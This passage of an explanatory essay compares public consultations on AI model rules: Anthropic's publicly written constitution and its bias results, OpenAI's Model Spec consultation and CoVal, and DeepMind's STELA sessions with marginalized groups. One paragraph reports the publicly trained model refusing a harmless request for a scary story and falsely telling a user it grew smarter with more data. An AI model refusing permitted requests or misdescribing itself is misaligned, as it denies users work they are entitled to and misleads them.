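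|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The models were equally capable. A gap of 22 Elo points means raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time, so the difference in harmlessness is small. Its direction is uncertain because the score is labeled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table.

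The two models did not differ in how much they favored liberals or conservatives on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. But the model trained on the public's rules matched every political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for impartiality rather than a model that shared their politics.

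The most striking result was that the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. A typical question might describe two job applicants, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and ask which was less competent without giving any evidence. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information.

Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, public participation could have reduced bias only through the principles it produced. Anthropic's staff could probably have achieved the same result by writing similar principles themselves. Several of the public's principles favor answers like "there isn't enough information". One of these, which opposes giving information without high confidence in it, came almost word for word from one of the researchers' starting statements. By contrast, about a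 quarter of Anthropic's principles concerned matters such as AI seeking power or threatening humanity, which have little to do with stereotypes.

The case for participation is stronger for disability, because participants raised the subject themselves. Even there, the researchers didn't retrain the model without the disability principle to see whether the improvement disappeared. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

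The wording also had effects that voters probably did not intend. One principle favored the response that is "least scary", and the public's model refused a user's request for a scary story. Another favored responses that indicate learning from mistakes, and the model told a user that it became smarter as it saw more data. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

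The study can't show that the public's model served any group better. The participants never tried it, and the researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. So we don't know whether disabled participants supported the disability principle more than others did, or whether they would have liked the resulting model.

### OpenAI asks people in 19 countries

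OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people took part, who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the United Kingdom, India, Kenya and Japan. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

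OpenAI asked each participant to rank four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, without asking them to read the Spec. The researchers generated most of the responses to represent different opinions about the best answer, so participants were less likely to have only similar ones to choose from. Participants also explained their rankings and rated criteria for a good answer.

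To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking and had it rank the same responses. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have often agreed with people even without the Spec. Comparing the same model's rankings with and without the Spec would show how much difference it makes. A minority could also be dissatisfied despite the high average.

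The researchers turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked these against participants' explanations. The second method was slower but revealed preferences the first missed, such as wanting a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

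### What changed and what didn't

OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the consultation, gives examples of each outcome.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until OpenAI has done more research and product work on safeguards |
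| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |

The adopted change was a clarification and kept the ban on manipulation that exploits the characteristics of a person or group. OpenAI didn't adopt the two proposals that would have changed more, although many participants supported them. The company says it was less likely to accept changes to the Spec's higher-level rules, which take priority over lower-level ones.

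OpenAI had a good reason to refuse the proposal about tailored political content, because someone who ranks four responses to one prompt can't easily consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of a million voters. But the refusal also shows that the consultation was advisory. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it left disagreement among them for later research.

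In *CoVal*, a follow-up on that disagreement, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released two versions of the criteria that participants had written and rated. The full version has about 15 criteria for each prompt, some of which conflict. The short version keeps up to four that are highly rated and compatible. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, only the full version includes a request to explain the relevant Islamic context.

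The researchers then tested both versions on new responses, using 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. The short version matched the participants' combined ranking in 76% of comparisons and the full version in 75%. These similar scores don't show that nothing is lost by dropping the less popular criteria, because a test against a combined ranking would hardly detect a loss that affected only a few people. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

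### Do the current rules draw on public input?

Public consultation has shaped OpenAI's rules for its models, at least indirectly. In August 2025, the company said it would include the changes it had adopted from public input in the next version of its Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* said that the document had evolved partly through public feedback and that the company was investing in collective alignment.

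On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so changes from the consultation may well have survived. It isn't clear whether the public had any say in choosing the five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct its models within them.

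There is less evidence that Anthropic consulted the public. Its new constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models, but that doesn't show whether members of the public were among them. The company's *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they want from AI and what they fear. The Societal Impacts team says it uses its research to change Claude's behavior, but doesn't say that these answers affected the constitution. The answers also came only from Claude users who chose to respond, so they can't represent people who stopped using Claude because it served them badly.

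Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that explains at length why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. This form may make public input harder to use, because a long argument is harder to vote on than a single sentence. OpenAI's method of having people rank responses would still work.

### Asking marginalized groups separately

Both consultations looked for views that most people shared. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) instead held discussions with four historically marginalized groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asian people. Each of the 44 participants attended a 90-minute session with members of the same group.

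Experts on hate speech against each group suggested themes, and the researchers used a language model to generate conversations on these themes. Participants rated the chatbot's answers, discussed them and rated them again. In each group's first session, the moderator asked which themes were missing, and the researchers added them to the second session. The researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules and compared these with the rules for three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude (the 2023 version), DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2.

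| Type of rule | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

The emphasis on impartiality and facts resembles that of the constitution written by the American public. The researchers had deliberately left out the most toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to suggest rules against threats or abuse. The emphasis therefore doesn't show that these groups worried less about harm.

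The discussions also revealed problems that a vote on short statements would probably miss. In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot said that the user no longer counted as underprivileged after five years in the software industry. One participant objected to discouraging someone so quickly when cost could decide whether they continued their education. In another conversation, the chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in tech to a lack of access to computers and the internet. A participant called this only partly correct because it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools.

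With about ten people per group, STELA can't show how common these concerns are. The researchers didn't train a model on the rules, so it's unknown whether the rules would improve anyone's experience. STELA centered on these communities, but Google DeepMind's researchers led it. They chose the groups, the subject and the conversations, and wrote the rules.

### Advice without power

None of these participants could require a developer to follow the rules they asked for. Small groups can also be outvoted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern. Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can be extractive, meaning developers use a community's knowledge to improve products that mainly benefit the developers.

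Huang and colleagues designed their scoring rule to answer the first criticism, and it gives a large minority something close to a veto. But the rule protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group. As many as 196 of the 708 people in the larger opinion group could have opposed a statement without blocking it, if everyone else agreed. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members among the participants, far too few to block a statement. A veto also can't add a protection that others don't care about, which may be why the principles about non-Western audiences disappeared.

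Giving participants the final decision could also leave minorities worse off. A majority might vote for rules that allow insults against an unpopular group, and a developer with the power to refuse could prevent this. But that protection depends on the developer's judgment and interests, which the consultation was supposed to check.

Defenders can also point out that the public can criticize written rules even when it doesn't decide them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that people can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers. OpenAI also released its participants' responses, so outsiders can look for views the company passed over. This openness is an advantage over the secrecy around most companies' raters, but it helps small groups less if they lack the time or expertise to examine the data, and a developer can still ignore what outsiders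 find.

Developers could give affected groups more influence without letting them dictate every rule. For example, a company could promise in advance to hold back any rule about disability that most disabled participants oppose, and to explain publicly why it rejected any rule they supported. It would need to recruit enough disabled people to know what most of them think, and to record who they are, which Anthropic's consultation didn't do. It could also show them the final wording before adopting it. In STELA, outside experts, rather than the participants, checked whether the rules matched what participants had said.
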